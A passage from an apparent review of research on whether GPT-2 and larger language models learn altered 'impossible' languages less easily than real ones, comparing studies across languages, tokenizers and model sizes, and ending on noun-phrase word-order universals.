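In a further condition, the second-stage text was still English, but every word had a new code, as if the vocabulary were foreign. The gain from the informative sentences fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Yamaguchi and colleagues had frozen the transformer's layers after the first stage, so the layers kept whatever they had learned about agreement, but it helped little with unfamiliar words. Sharing just 1,000 tokens between the two stages brought the gain back. This suggests that GPT-2 small ties what it learns about agreement to particular words, whereas a rule about subjects should apply to any vocabulary.

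A network's starting values also affect whether it generalises by structure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained transformers on artificial questions that fitted both rules, with 80 different random starts for each setting. Although the training data were the same, the scores formed two clusters, with some runs generalising by structure and others not. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) likewise summarises earlier work as showing no consistent preference for structure in either recurrent networks or transformers.

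A different design can change this. The stack that DuSell and Cotterell added did so, though its effect varied by task. An earlier study found that a transformer with the same kind of stack predicts newspaper text better than a standard transformer with more weights, so the bias doesn't seem to worsen ordinary prediction. Such models would be obvious candidates for Hunter's comparisons.

These results don't establish how GPT-2 would do on Hunter's languages. The experiments on questions and agreement test which rule a model adopts when its training text fits more than one. In Hunter's languages, most sentences would show which rule is right, so the test would be how hard that rule is to learn. A model that shows no preference when the text is ambiguous might still learn one kind of rule faster from clear evidence. But the results give little reason to expect a strong human-like asymmetry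 from GPT-2 small.

### What a fair control needs

Hunter mainly requires that each rule in the altered language have a counterpart in the control. The two rules should also link items over similar distances. In the four examples for his first proposal, the marker averages three words from the verb in the structure-based language and is always four words away in the count-based one. One-word objects such as "it" and "them" are common in speech, so the difference could be larger in real text. A researcher could reduce it by keeping only sentences with longer objects, or by building several count-based languages with offsets of one to five words and checking whether any matches the structure-based one. Both languages should also use the same sentences, as those of Kallini and colleagues did.

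The choice of measure also matters, because the marker's position is more predictable in the count-based language than in the structure-based one. Suppose that after "He clean the bookshelf" the object is complete half the time, and that in ordinary English "today" comes next a quarter of the time. In the count-based language, "today" has a surprisal of 2 bits, and the marker comes later in a fixed place, so its surprisal is zero for a perfect predictor. In the structure-based language, the marker comes first and has a surprisal of 1 bit. Because the marker shows that the object is complete, the probability of "today" rises to one half, and its surprisal is also 1 bit. The total is 2 bits in both languages. Comparing perplexity over whole sentences would therefore be fair, but surprisal at the marker, which Kallini and colleagues used, would make the structure-based language look harder than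 it is.

Perplexity is not a fair measure if an alteration changes how much information the text contains. For this reason, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), which altered or removed small grammatical words such as "the", instead tested models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, altered in the same way as the text. If an alteration made a pair unusable in one language, the study dropped that pair for every language. It also built a separate tokenizer for each altered text, so that no language was split into word pieces chosen for another.

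Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, trained GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English. On tests of grammaticality, the models got worse only gradually as the alterations disrupted locality more. When generating text, they failed much more clearly and wrote far fewer good sentences at longer lengths. A comparison of counting with phrase structure should probably include both kinds of test.

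Bowers and Mitchell object that the hard languages are simply more complex, which suggests matching complexity as well. This is difficult because a rule's complexity depends on what the learner represents. "Put the marker at the end of the object" is a short rule for a learner that already represents objects and a long one for a learner that represents only strings of words. The experiment is supposed to test which of these learners GPT-2 resembles. Researchers can at least match properties they can measure without assuming the answer, such as sentence length, distance and local entropy.

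Finally, the experiment needs enough training runs. If a model's results fall into two clusters with equal probability, five runs will all land in the same cluster one time in sixteen, and the model would appear to have a consistent preference when it has none.

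## The same test in other languages

Kallini and colleagues altered only English, which has few word endings and a fairly rigid word order. If GPT-2 has trouble with altered languages because of how it learns, it should also have trouble with altered Russian or Turkish. In 2025 two groups ran that test on GPT-2 small and reached opposite conclusions. *Anything Goes?* reports that GPT-2 learned nearly every real language better than its altered versions, while Ziv and colleagues found "no systematic separation between the possible and the impossible".

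### Twelve languages, one set of sentences

*Anything Goes?* covers English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Polish, Russian, Turkish, Arabic and Chinese. It compares these languages with each other as well as with altered versions, so the text had to have the same content in all twelve. The dataset has about a million sentences, each available in all twelve languages. Most are film subtitles, and the rest come mainly from TED talks, web pages and the Bible. The English version has about 10 million words, a tenth of what Kallini and colleagues used.

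Each language had nine altered versions. Seven used the fixed shuffles, local shuffles and even-odd order from Kallini and colleagues. The Georgetown group added a full reversal and a swap of neighbouring tokens (first with second, third with fourth, and so on). All nine are reversible. The group trained three models on each version for 1,200 steps and tested them on 10,000 new sentences.

In 107 of the 108 comparisons, the real language had the lower average perplexity throughout training. The exception was Italian with its neighbouring tokens swapped, which did slightly better than real Italian, but the difference was not significant. The altered versions of English ranked in the same order of difficulty as in the original study.

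However, many of the gaps were small. The table gives the number of languages in which a gap was still statistically significant at the end of training.

| Altered version | Languages with a significant gap (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Fixed shuffles | 9 (and Portuguese, for one shuffle of three) |
| Local shuffle, windows of ten | 9 |
| Even-odd | 7 |
| Full reversal | 7 |
| Local shuffle, windows of five | 6 |
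| Local shuffle, windows of three | 5 |
| Neighbouring tokens swapped | 4 |

In Dutch, Russian and Turkish, all nine gaps were significant, while French and Italian had none. With only three runs, a gap may not be significant either because it is small or because results vary widely between runs. In French, all nine gaps were significant after 200 steps, but none were after 800. GPT-2 evidently learned real French faster, but these runs can't show that it ended up predicting real French any better.

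### Nine languages and 54 pairs

Ziv and colleagues used Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They took 90 million tokens of Wikipedia for each language, so the content differed between languages. They made six altered versions, shown here with English examples. The last column gives the number of languages in which the real version was easier to learn.

| Altered version | Control | Altered | Real version easier |
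|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | The dog will chase the cat | dog The chase will cat the | 8 of 9 |
| First and third words swapped | The dog will chase the cat | will dog The chase the cat | 2 of 9 |
| Full reversal, with a marker | The dog # will chase the cat | cat the chase will # dog The | 2 of 9 |
| Partial reversal, after a marker | The dog # will chase the cat | The dog # cat the chase will | 16 of 27 for these three together |
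| Verb marker moved three words | The dog chased V the big cat | The dog chased the big cat V | |
| Fixed shuffle | The dog will chase the cat | chase the The cat will dog | |

They trained GPT-2 for 3,000 steps and recorded its perplexity on held-out text every 100 steps. For each pair they then averaged the difference between the two learning curves:

mean error = (1/N) Σ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the perplexity on the control at the i-th measurement, Mᵢ is the perplexity on the altered version, and N is the number of measurements. A negative value means that GPT-2 predicted the real language better. The value was negative in 28 of the 54 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). Ziv and colleagues report that the two curves coincide almost completely in most pairs.

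### Comparing languages with one another

Both groups also tested whether GPT-2 has lower perplexity on real languages as a whole than on altered ones. In *Anything Goes?*, real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled within windows of three. The Georgetown group trained a simple classifier to label each language as real or altered from GPT-2's perplexities during training. Its macro F1, which counts misses and false alarms for each label and averages the two results, was 0.75 out of 1. A classifier that always answered "altered" would have scored about 0.47, since nine tenths of the languages were altered. Perplexity therefore helps distinguish real languages from altered ones, but their perplexities overlap considerably.

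Ziv and colleagues considered full separation too strict a requirement, because history and communication also affect which languages exist, so they compared two variances instead. The across-language variance is how much the difficulty of one version, such as full reversal, varies over the nine languages. The within-language variance is how much difficulty varies over the real and altered versions of one language. If GPT-2 separated the possible from the impossible, they argue, real languages should cluster together and altered ones should be much harder, making the within-language variance larger. They measured difficulty by the lowest perplexity a model reached and by the area under its learning curve. On both measures, the across-language variance was much larger. Russian, Italian and all their altered versions were harder than every version of every other language.

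This test can fail even when GPT-2 finds every altered version harder than the original. Take some invented perplexities:

| | Real | Altered version A | Altered version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 48 | 52 |
| German | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| Russian | 90 | 108 | 117 |

Every alteration raises perplexity by 20% or 30%. But the variance between languages averages about 580, and the variance between versions of the same language only about 70. The test therefore measures whether altering a language changes perplexity more than switching to another language does. The differences between languages depend on the content of the text and on how the tokenizer divides it, and Ziv and colleagues did not match the content across languages.

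They have a point that perplexity doesn't measure how possible a language is. If it did, English with its words shuffled within groups of three would count as more possible than Russian, which children acquire without difficulty. Perplexity makes sense here only for comparing a language with its own control. The two studies still disagree on that comparison, with 107 of 108 pairs in the expected direction in one and 28 of 54 in the other.

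### Direction and size

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of alterations. Eight of the nine in *Anything Goes?* are shuffles, which separate words from their old neighbours. Ziv and colleagues used two such shuffles. Swapping the first and third words leaves most of a long sentence untouched, and a full reversal keeps all neighbours together, so it hardly changes the local entropy that Someya and colleagues measured. These two alterations, which account for 18 of the 54 pairs, should therefore make almost no difference to a learner biased towards locality.

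Counting directions gives these pairs the same weight as any others. If GPT-2 has no preference between two versions, the sign of the mean error is close to random, and adding more such pairs moves the share in the expected direction towards half. Without the two alterations, 24 of 36 pairs go in the expected direction, and the same test gives p = 0.065. Leaving them out after seeing the results isn't a fair test either, but it shows how much the total depends on which alterations the researchers included.

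The pairs aren't independent, although the test assumes they are. Each language has three controls and six altered versions, which makes 81 training texts. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing at about an hour per run, so they apparently trained one model on each text, as Wang and Ma did. Both kinds of swap and the fixed shuffle share a control, so if that one run went badly by chance, all three comparisons would favour the altered language.

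None of this explains the fixed shuffle. It was among the hardest languages for GPT-2 in Kallini and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and *Anything Goes?*. A model reading from left to right also has to start predicting before it knows the sentence's length, which determines the shuffle. Yet in the results of Ziv and colleagues, GPT-2 separated no alteration from real text more reliably than swapping neighbours, the mildest shuffle in *Anything Goes?*. Their set-up is probably unusual in some way, because GPT-2 separated a light shuffle from real text more reliably than a drastic one.

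### Word order on a sliding scale

A study from March 2026 helps to narrow down what that might be. In *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models*, researchers at Göttingen and Groningen replaced the list of separate alterations with a single adjustable number, θ. It sets the probability of each possible order of a sentence's words:

P(order) = e^(−θd) / Z

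Here d is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that would restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. "Dog the will cats chase" is two swaps away from "The dog will chase cats", and the full reversal is ten. At θ = 1, the order with two swaps is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as likely as the original. A large positive θ almost always gives the original order, θ = 0 makes all 120 orders equally likely, and a large negative θ almost always gives the reversal. The researchers always moved whole words. For each setting, they drew one order per sentence length and used it for every sentence of that length.

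The text came from speeches in the European Parliament, with 650,000 training sentences in each of ten languages. English, Danish, Swedish, French and Portuguese have fairly fixed word order. Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish have freer order, because word endings show who does what to whom. The researchers trained 1,400 small transformers, five for each of 28 settings of θ in each language.

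In all ten languages, surprisal rose as the order became more irregular and was highest around θ = 0. Reversed orders had slightly lower surprisal than the corresponding unreversed ones. The difference was about 6% of the extra surprisal of a fully irregular order, and it was statistically significant. So when Ziv and colleagues found full reversal easier to predict than real text in seven of nine languages, the result may have reflected a real but slight advantage for reversed orders.

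As a group, languages with free word order were not less affected by shuffling than other languages (p = 0.55). The researchers found that vocabulary statistics better explained how much shuffling affected each language.

| | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that the 100 commonest words make up | 55% | 34% |
| Different words in the text | 70,536 | 363,154 |
| Tokens per word | 1.11 | 1.43 |

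They predicted each language's surprisal at every setting of θ from nine such statistics, using a formula fitted only to the other nine languages. The predictions accounted for 97% of the variation.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the surprisal curves have much the same shape in every language, so almost any prediction will capture most of the variation. The number of characters per token, which the researchers included as an uninformative comparison, accounted for 85%, and the label "free" or "fixed" for 94%. Looking at one setting of θ at a time is fairer, because only differences between languages remain. The vocabulary statistics then explained 79% of the variation on average, the free-or-fixed label 65%, and characters per token none. Vocabulary seems to be the better predictor, but the evidence comes from ten European languages, and the nine statistics are highly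 correlated with one another. The analysis also can't show that vocabulary causes the differences.

### Tokenizers

The two groups divided text into tokens in very different ways. The Georgetown group first tried training a tokenizer for each language on its own 10 million words. The results were unstable, and the best vocabulary size varied between languages. The group then used ready-made tokenizers, each trained on a large body of text in one language, most with a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces, making each token a whole word, and limited the vocabulary to 50,257 in every language.

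Ziv and colleagues concede that their method may put languages with complicated word forms at a disadvantage, but they don't expect this to affect comparisons within a language, since the control and the altered version use the same tokens. The choice of tokens still changes what a shuffle does. When the Georgetown group shuffled tokens, they separated the pieces of words, as Kallini and colleagues had done with "books", "he" and "lf", while Ziv and colleagues kept every word whole. The Göttingen group tried both methods and found that shuffling pieces of words raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words, with the largest increases in languages such as Finnish and Czech, where words tend to have more pieces.

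The results in *Anything Goes?* loosely fit this. Russian, Turkish and Polish averaged about two tokens per word, and nearly all their altered versions were significantly harder than the originals. Dutch and Arabic don't fit. Dutch had the same clear gaps with only 1.5 tokens per word, while Arabic had fewer clear gaps despite having 2.2.

Whole-word tokens can't be the full explanation, because the Göttingen group found large gaps when it shuffled whole words. But its models received words in pieces, so they could represent any word. A model limited to a list of 50,257 words receives every rarer word as the same "unknown" token. The Finnish parliamentary text has more than 360,000 different words, so a list of that length must leave out far more of Finnish than of English. An unknown token gives a model little information about its neighbours and is easy to predict if it is common. Both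 effects could shrink the gap between real and shuffled text, though no one seems to have tested this directly.

Vocabulary size matters even with word pieces. The Göttingen group varied it from 258 to 64,000. As the vocabulary grew, the disadvantage of a fully irregular order levelled off or shrank for most of the languages with fixed order, and kept increasing for the others. Using the same size for every language therefore doesn't make the comparison neutral. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports this on a larger scale, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. The tokenizer affected performance in every language, most of all in those with little training text, and the properties associated with a good tokenizer differed between languages.

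### Training

Besides the tokenizer, Ziv and colleagues mention differences in training set size and training procedure, such as the warm-up. They used no warm-up, so the adjustments to the model were at full size from the first step. Kallini and colleagues got the same ranking with three different warm-ups but never trained without one. The Göttingen group used a warm-up of only five steps out of 1,000 and still found that irregular orders were harder in every language. The lack of warm-up is therefore unlikely to have erased the gaps.

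The amount of text may matter more. Kallini and colleagues and Ziv and colleagues both trained for 3,000 steps with 512 passages per step, but each run took the first group about a day and the second about an hour. Their graphics cards differed, but probably not enough to explain a factor of 24. Most likely, Ziv and colleagues used much shorter passages, so their models were trained on far less text. In Kallini and colleagues' study, perplexities began to diverge only after about 500 steps, and models trained on much less text may not have reached that point.

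In related work from the same group, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a different transformer for longer, spending 48 hours on each version of English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Some altered versions were again easier than the originals. But the four alterations were the two reversals, the swap of the first and third words, and the verb marker. Because none of them was a shuffle, we can't tell from this experiment whether longer training would have produced the gaps that other researchers find.

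### Whether the result should survive such choices

Ziv and colleagues admit that their choices could have biased the results in their favour. But they argue that, as long as the set-up is reasonable, a sound link between learning curves and human languages should not be "so fragile as to break based on hyperparameter choices" (hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training).

Children learn languages under very different conditions and still, as far as anyone knows, end up with the same kinds of grammar. If GPT-2's preference for real languages appeared only with one tokenizer and one training schedule, it would be a result of those settings and would be hard to use to explain why some languages don't exist. It would also be weak evidence about which languages are hard for language models in general.

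The same argument applies to a negative result. A study that finds no preference under one set of choices needs to show that the result holds under others, and a single run of each model is weak evidence of that. When the alteration moves tokens, changing the tokenizer also changes the altered language, so two studies that shuffle different units are running different tests.

The evidence is also more consistent for some alterations than for others. Kallini and colleagues found drastic shuffles harder than real text, as did Someya and colleagues with two types of network, the Georgetown group in most of its languages and the Göttingen group in all of them. These studies agree despite using different tokenizers, texts, training schedules and models, so Ziv and colleagues are the exception. For reversals, the gaps are small in every study and change sign from one study to another, as one would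 expect if GPT-2 has almost no preference. Kallini and Potts say that the four-language experiment by Ziv and colleagues presents a "more mixed picture" than the studies that favour real languages. Together, though, the studies suggest that GPT-2's bias against scattering related words holds across languages, and that its supposed bias against reversal does not.

The remaining puzzle is why the fixed shuffle had so little effect in one set-up. Both groups have published their code, so someone could investigate this by switching from whole words to word pieces and keeping everything else the same, including the nine languages and six alterations. Five runs on each of the 81 texts would take about 400 hours of computing, less than a quarter of what Kallini and colleagues used for English alone.

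## Impossible languages and larger models

GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so its trouble with shuffled English might be due only to its size. Jia and colleagues tested this by giving Kallini and colleagues' altered texts to Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 or 3 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion. They conclude that large models learn impossible languages about as well as possible ones, unless the alteration is random.

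### Smaller gaps in larger models

The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on its control. A dash means Jia and colleagues give no figure.

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd | 30.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
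| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | – | – |
| Marker four tokens late | 8.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The count-based rule raised GPT-2's perplexity by a third but barely affected the largest Qwen model. No model had trouble with full reversal, and Llama did slightly better on it than on the control. The gap for the random shuffle did not shrink as models got larger.

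Jia and colleagues say these results fit Chomsky's prediction better than the findings on GPT-2 do. *Large language models are not about natural language* had already interpreted the GPT-2 results as supporting that prediction, arguing that only random shuffling made much difference. That was wrong about GPT-2, which had clear trouble with the fixed shuffle and the even-odd order. It is closer to the truth for Qwen 14B, although both shuffles still raised its perplexity by at least 10%.

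### A head start in English

Kallini and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the models learned only from the altered text. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen, which means they continued training existing models on a small new text. By their figures, Llama 3.2 had already trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. The altered text had about 10 million words, roughly a millionth as much.

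A model already trained on English has learned its vocabulary, its grammar and a great deal about which words go together, so it only has to learn how the altered text differs from English. The German adults who learned invented Italian rules could also build on a grammar they already had, but a child growing up with an impossible language would have no earlier language to draw on. The fine-tuning results therefore show that a model trained on English can easily learn some variations on it. This is compatible with the same variations being hard for GPT-2 to learn from scratch.

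Whether the GPT-2 column is a fair baseline depends on how Jia and colleagues trained that model. They describe earlier studies as training GPT-2 from scratch and their own billion-weight models as fine-tuned, but do not specify which they did with GPT-2. If they trained it from scratch, it differs from the other models in pretraining as well as size. If they fine-tuned OpenAI's released version, it had pretraining too, though much less of it.

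An experiment that needs little compute could measure the head start directly. A researcher would fine-tune OpenAI's released GPT-2 small on each altered language and train a second copy from scratch on the same text. The two models would have the same size and tokenizer, so any difference between their gaps would come from the earlier training.

### Size, model family and tokenizer

If size were the main cause, the gaps should shrink steadily as models grow within one family, but they barely do. For the fixed shuffle, Qwen's gap was 21.8% at 0.5 billion weights and 22.5% at 7 billion, and it fell only at 14 billion. With the marker placed four words late, the gap was 2.2% for the smallest Qwen but 14.5% for Llama 1B, which is twice as large. Most of the improvement in the table comes from switching from GPT-2 to another family, and the families differ in their training text, design and tokenizers.

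Tokenizers also make the raw perplexities incomparable. On ordinary English the perplexity was 23.24 for GPT-2 and 2.47 for Qwen 14B, but part of the difference can come from how each tokenizer divides the text. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits of surprisal. The perplexity is 16 if the tokenizer treats the word as one token, but only 4 if it splits the word in two, because the surprisal then averages 2 bits per token. The percentages in the table reduce this problem because each compares a model with itself, but they don't remove it, since the shuffles move tokens and so produce a different language for each tokenizer.

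A more serious problem is that some of the Qwen figures are lower than seems possible. For a random order of nine different tokens, any learner needs at least about 2 bits per token, which is a perplexity of just over 4. This minimum rises with sentence length, and BabyLM sentences average about ten words. Yet the reported perplexity on the random shuffle is 3.62 for Qwen 0.5B and 3.44 for Qwen 14B. Perhaps the averages include tokens that are trivial to predict, such as the padding that programs often add to bring short sentences to a standard length. That would make every Qwen gap look smaller than it is.

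The random shuffle offers a rough correction because it is about equally unpredictable for every model. The next table gives each altered language's extra bits per token as a share of the random shuffle's. Padding would not change these shares, because it would dilute both numbers equally.

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Qwen 0.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shuffle | 75% | 68% | 48% | 47% |
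| Even-odd | 43% | 43% | 21% | 29% |
| Marker four words late | 46% | 7% | 19% | 4% |

On this measure, Qwen 0.5B had nearly as much difficulty with the two shuffles as GPT-2 did, despite the large advantage of its size and pre-training. A perfect learner would score 0% on the fixed shuffle, but the largest model still scored about half as high as it would on complete disorder. The bias against scattering related words evidently weakens in larger, pre-trained models but doesn't disappear. The difficulty with the count-based marker nearly disappears in Qwen, even at 0.5 billion weights.

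### Is it meaning?

Jia and colleagues explain their results with what they call semantic coherence, or how well a language conveys meaning through its structure. They score ordinary English at 0. Languages with a reversible alteration score −1, because a reader who knows the rule can recover the full meaning. The random shuffle scores −2, because no rule can recover the original. They argue that small models depend on grammar, while large ones rely on meaning and can therefore handle any reordering that preserves it.

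These scores don't predict the results. Full reversal, the even-odd order and the fixed shuffle all score −1, yet their gaps for Llama 3B were −0.5%, 15.0% and 36.6%. Information locality explains this ranking much better. The random shuffle doesn't require an explanation in terms of meaning either, since no learner can predict a random order. Its gap tends to grow with model size, as expected, because a better model needs fewer bits for the word order of ordinary English. The control therefore improves, while the number of bits the randomness adds stays the same.

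Jia and colleagues also disabled one layer at a time and measured how much perplexity rose. Disabling a higher layer raised it by about 7 points in the smaller models but only about 0.5 in the largest. Earlier research had linked lower layers with grammar and higher ones with meaning, so Jia and colleagues conclude that large models process meaning more robustly. But the rise could also shrink for two reasons unrelated to meaning. They measured it in points of perplexity, and a 20% rise is 4.6 points from a starting level of 23 but only 0.5 points from 2.5. Disabling one layer also removes a smaller share of a network that has more layers.

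A direct test would replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, as Tettamanti and colleagues did for their Italian participants, and then apply the same alterations. If large models handle the altered text by relying on meaning, the gap between their performance on the original and altered text should widen.

Jia and colleagues also report that a modified training method, which limits how much the weights can grow, lets Llama 3B learn some altered languages better than ordinary English, the control. The new method lowered its perplexity on full reversal from 5.07 to 4.81, below the 5.00 it scored on the control with the ordinary method. But they don't give a control result for the new method, which might well have improved the control by just as much.

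### Probabilities and odd sentences

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* tests existing models instead of training new ones. A group led from Barcelona measured the surprisal of whole sentences in eight models with 1 to 32 billion weights, from the Gemma, Pythia, Mistral, DeepSeek, OLMo and Qwen families. They call a sentence "impossible" if it breaks the grammar of its own language, which is different from an impossible language.

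They wrote 50 sentences of each of five types, with endings that differed as in this example:

| Type | "John was craving a glass of …" | Surprisal compared with the ungrammatical type |
|---|---|---|
| Common | cold water | (the baseline for every pair) |
| Less common | cold beer | Lower in all eight models |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | |
| Odd in practice | cold tears | No significant difference in seven models, higher in one |
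| Nonsensical | cold laptops | Higher in all eight |

The group predicted that if probability reflects grammar, the ungrammatical sentences would have the highest surprisal. Instead, "cold laptops" had higher surprisal than "water cold" in every model, by 2.3 to 4.7 bits on average. They conclude that ungrammatical sentences have no distinctive surprisal, so probabilities can't reveal whether a model knows the rules.

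Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this pattern is to be expected. They were answering earlier papers by members of the same group, but the argument applies here as well. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express that message and on whether the speaker makes an error in expressing it. In terms of surprisal:

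grammatical sentence ≈ surprisal of the message

ungrammatical sentence ≈ surprisal of the message + cost of the error

Here are some invented numbers, in bits, for a model that knows English word order perfectly well:

| Message | Right order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| cold water | 20 | 28 |
| cold laptops | 32 | 40 |

The model assigns 8 more bits of surprisal to the wrong order in both rows. "Cold laptops" still has a higher surprisal than "water cold" because people rarely talk about cold laptops. A test of grammar should compare sentences within a row, but the Barcelona experiment compared them across the two rows.

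Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of the English pairs. But across all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon.

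In a revised version of their paper, the Barcelona group reply that matched pairs work only because the experimenter has excluded every other source of surprise, so bad grammar inevitably coincides with high surprisal. They are right that nobody can infer from a single sentence's surprisal that it is ungrammatical, and Hu and colleagues don't dispute this. Their claim is about controlled comparisons, and most of the experiments on altered languages rest on such comparisons, since the altered text and its control have the same content.

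The Barcelona sentences have a further limitation, which the group acknowledge. "Water cold" breaks a rule of English, but Spanish speakers normally put the adjective after the noun. A model trained mainly on English will assign high surprisal to Spanish word order in an English sentence, even though Spanish is a possible language. Its surprisal therefore reflects what is unusual in its training text, whether or not any human language allows it.

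### Teaching a rule in the prompt

Trained models can also pick up a new rule from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, used this to adapt the 2003 brain-scanning experiment. They gave six models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B, ten sentences labelled as following a rule or breaking it. The model then had to judge a new sentence. Half of the rules were ordinary grammar and the other half were invented. Llama 3.1 70B had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

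| Rule | English | Italian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grammar (average of three rules) | 97% | 83% | 92% |
| Negation at a fixed position | 81% | 80% | 99% |
| Sentence reversed | 61% | 52% | 63% |
| Question word at a fixed position | 62% | | |
| Article agrees with the last noun | | 50% | |
| Past-tense marker at a fixed position | | | 99% |

The German speakers in 2003 reached 91.6% on a very similar set of invented Italian rules, while this model averaged 61%. The comparison is unfair to the model because the people had much more practice.

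The gap between ordinary and invented rules is also hard to interpret. For ordinary grammar, the wrong sentences were like "a woman reads chapter a", which a model can reject without learning anything from the prompt. For reversal, the model's knowledge of English would mislead it, because the wrong answer, "chapter a reads a woman", sounds more like English than the correct one, "chapter a reads woman a". Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the English test with nonsense words to reduce the influence of prior knowledge, and the 70B model's advantage on ordinary rules fell from about 29 points to 12. The nonsense sentences still contained "a", "the" and "by", so familiar grammar could also explain some of the remaining advantage.

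Models did not necessarily need to count to follow the count-based rules either. The English negation examples all follow one pattern, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter", where "doesn't" is both the fifth word and the second to last. A model could succeed by placing it between the last article and its noun, and only sentences of varying length would show which rule it had learned.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most for each rule. These sets overlapped more between two ordinary rules than between an ordinary rule and an invented one. Switching off the neurons for ordinary rules hurt performance on those rules more than switching off the neurons for invented rules did. On the invented rules, the choice of which set to switch off made no significant difference in any of the three languages. The models thus seem to have some neurons that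 specialise in familiar grammar, but there is little evidence that others specialise in count-based rules.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues gave language models explicit rules for invented languages, without sample sentences. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model, and a Qwen model, which they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one task, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When it presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the rare pairs made up a median of 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output. When the prompt included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2%. The Llama model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

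Zimmerman and colleagues left out counting because, they argue, competence in a language does not require it. They also designed word-order rules that depend on odd and even numbers, similar to the negation rule that Wang and Ma gave to GPT-2, but they are saving those results for a second paper. So far, they have shown that models can follow descriptions of very strange languages, but not that models can learn a count-based grammar.

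GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their low scores on reversal and agreement probably don't reflect what current models can do. Current models can also reason at length before they answer, and one that can number the words of a sentence in its reasoning should easily put "no" after the third word. Doing so would resemble an adult solving a puzzle, which Hunter distinguishes from a child acquiring a language.

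## The order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective and noun

Researchers invented the altered languages discussed so far, so it is often unclear how close each one comes to something people could speak. For the noun phrase, linguists have documented in detail which word orders occur in natural languages and which do not. "These three red houses" consists of a demonstrative, a numeral, an adjective and a noun, which can be arranged in 24 orders. Thai speakers say the equivalent of "houses red three these", and Basque speakers say "three houses red these". No known language has "red these three houses" as its normal order. Researchers have now tested which of these orders people and language models prefer.

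### Universal 20

In 1963 the linguist Joseph Greenberg published a list of generalisations about the world's languages, and the twentieth concerns the order of these four words. Greenberg claimed that modifiers before the noun always come in the order demonstrative, numeral, adjective, as in English, and that for modifiers after the noun "the order is either the same or its exact opposite". Twelve of the 24 possible orders fit this description.

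Linguists soon found exceptions to Greenberg's universal among languages that put these modifiers after the noun. Speakers of Luo and Gabra say the equivalent of "houses three red these". Guglielmo Cinque searched published descriptions of languages for *Deriving Greenberg's Universal 20 and Its Exceptions* (2005), found 14 orders in use and ranked them roughly by frequency. Matthew Dryer found 18 in a sample of 576 languages in *On the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective, and noun* (2018). Ferrer-i-Cancho's *The optimal placement of the head in the noun phrase* (2024) reprints Dryer's counts. Cinque has since collected data on 2,281 languages and still accepts only the original 14 orders, as reported in *The superiority of a movement approach to Greenberg's Universal 20* (2025).

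| Order | Cinque, 2005 | Dryer, of 576 languages | Cinque, 2025, of 2,281 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| houses red three these | very many | 182 | 652 |
| these three red houses | very many | 113 | 457 |
| three houses red these | few | 67 | 253 |
| these houses red three | many | 53 | 214 |
| these three houses red | many | 40 | 190 |
| these red houses three | very few | 12 | 52 |
| three red houses these | very few | 8 | 55 |
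| red houses three these | very few | 5 | 34 |
| houses red these three | few | 36 | 105 |
| houses these red three | very few | 13 | 33 |
| these houses three red | very few | 12 | 49 |
| houses three red these | few | 11 | 73 |
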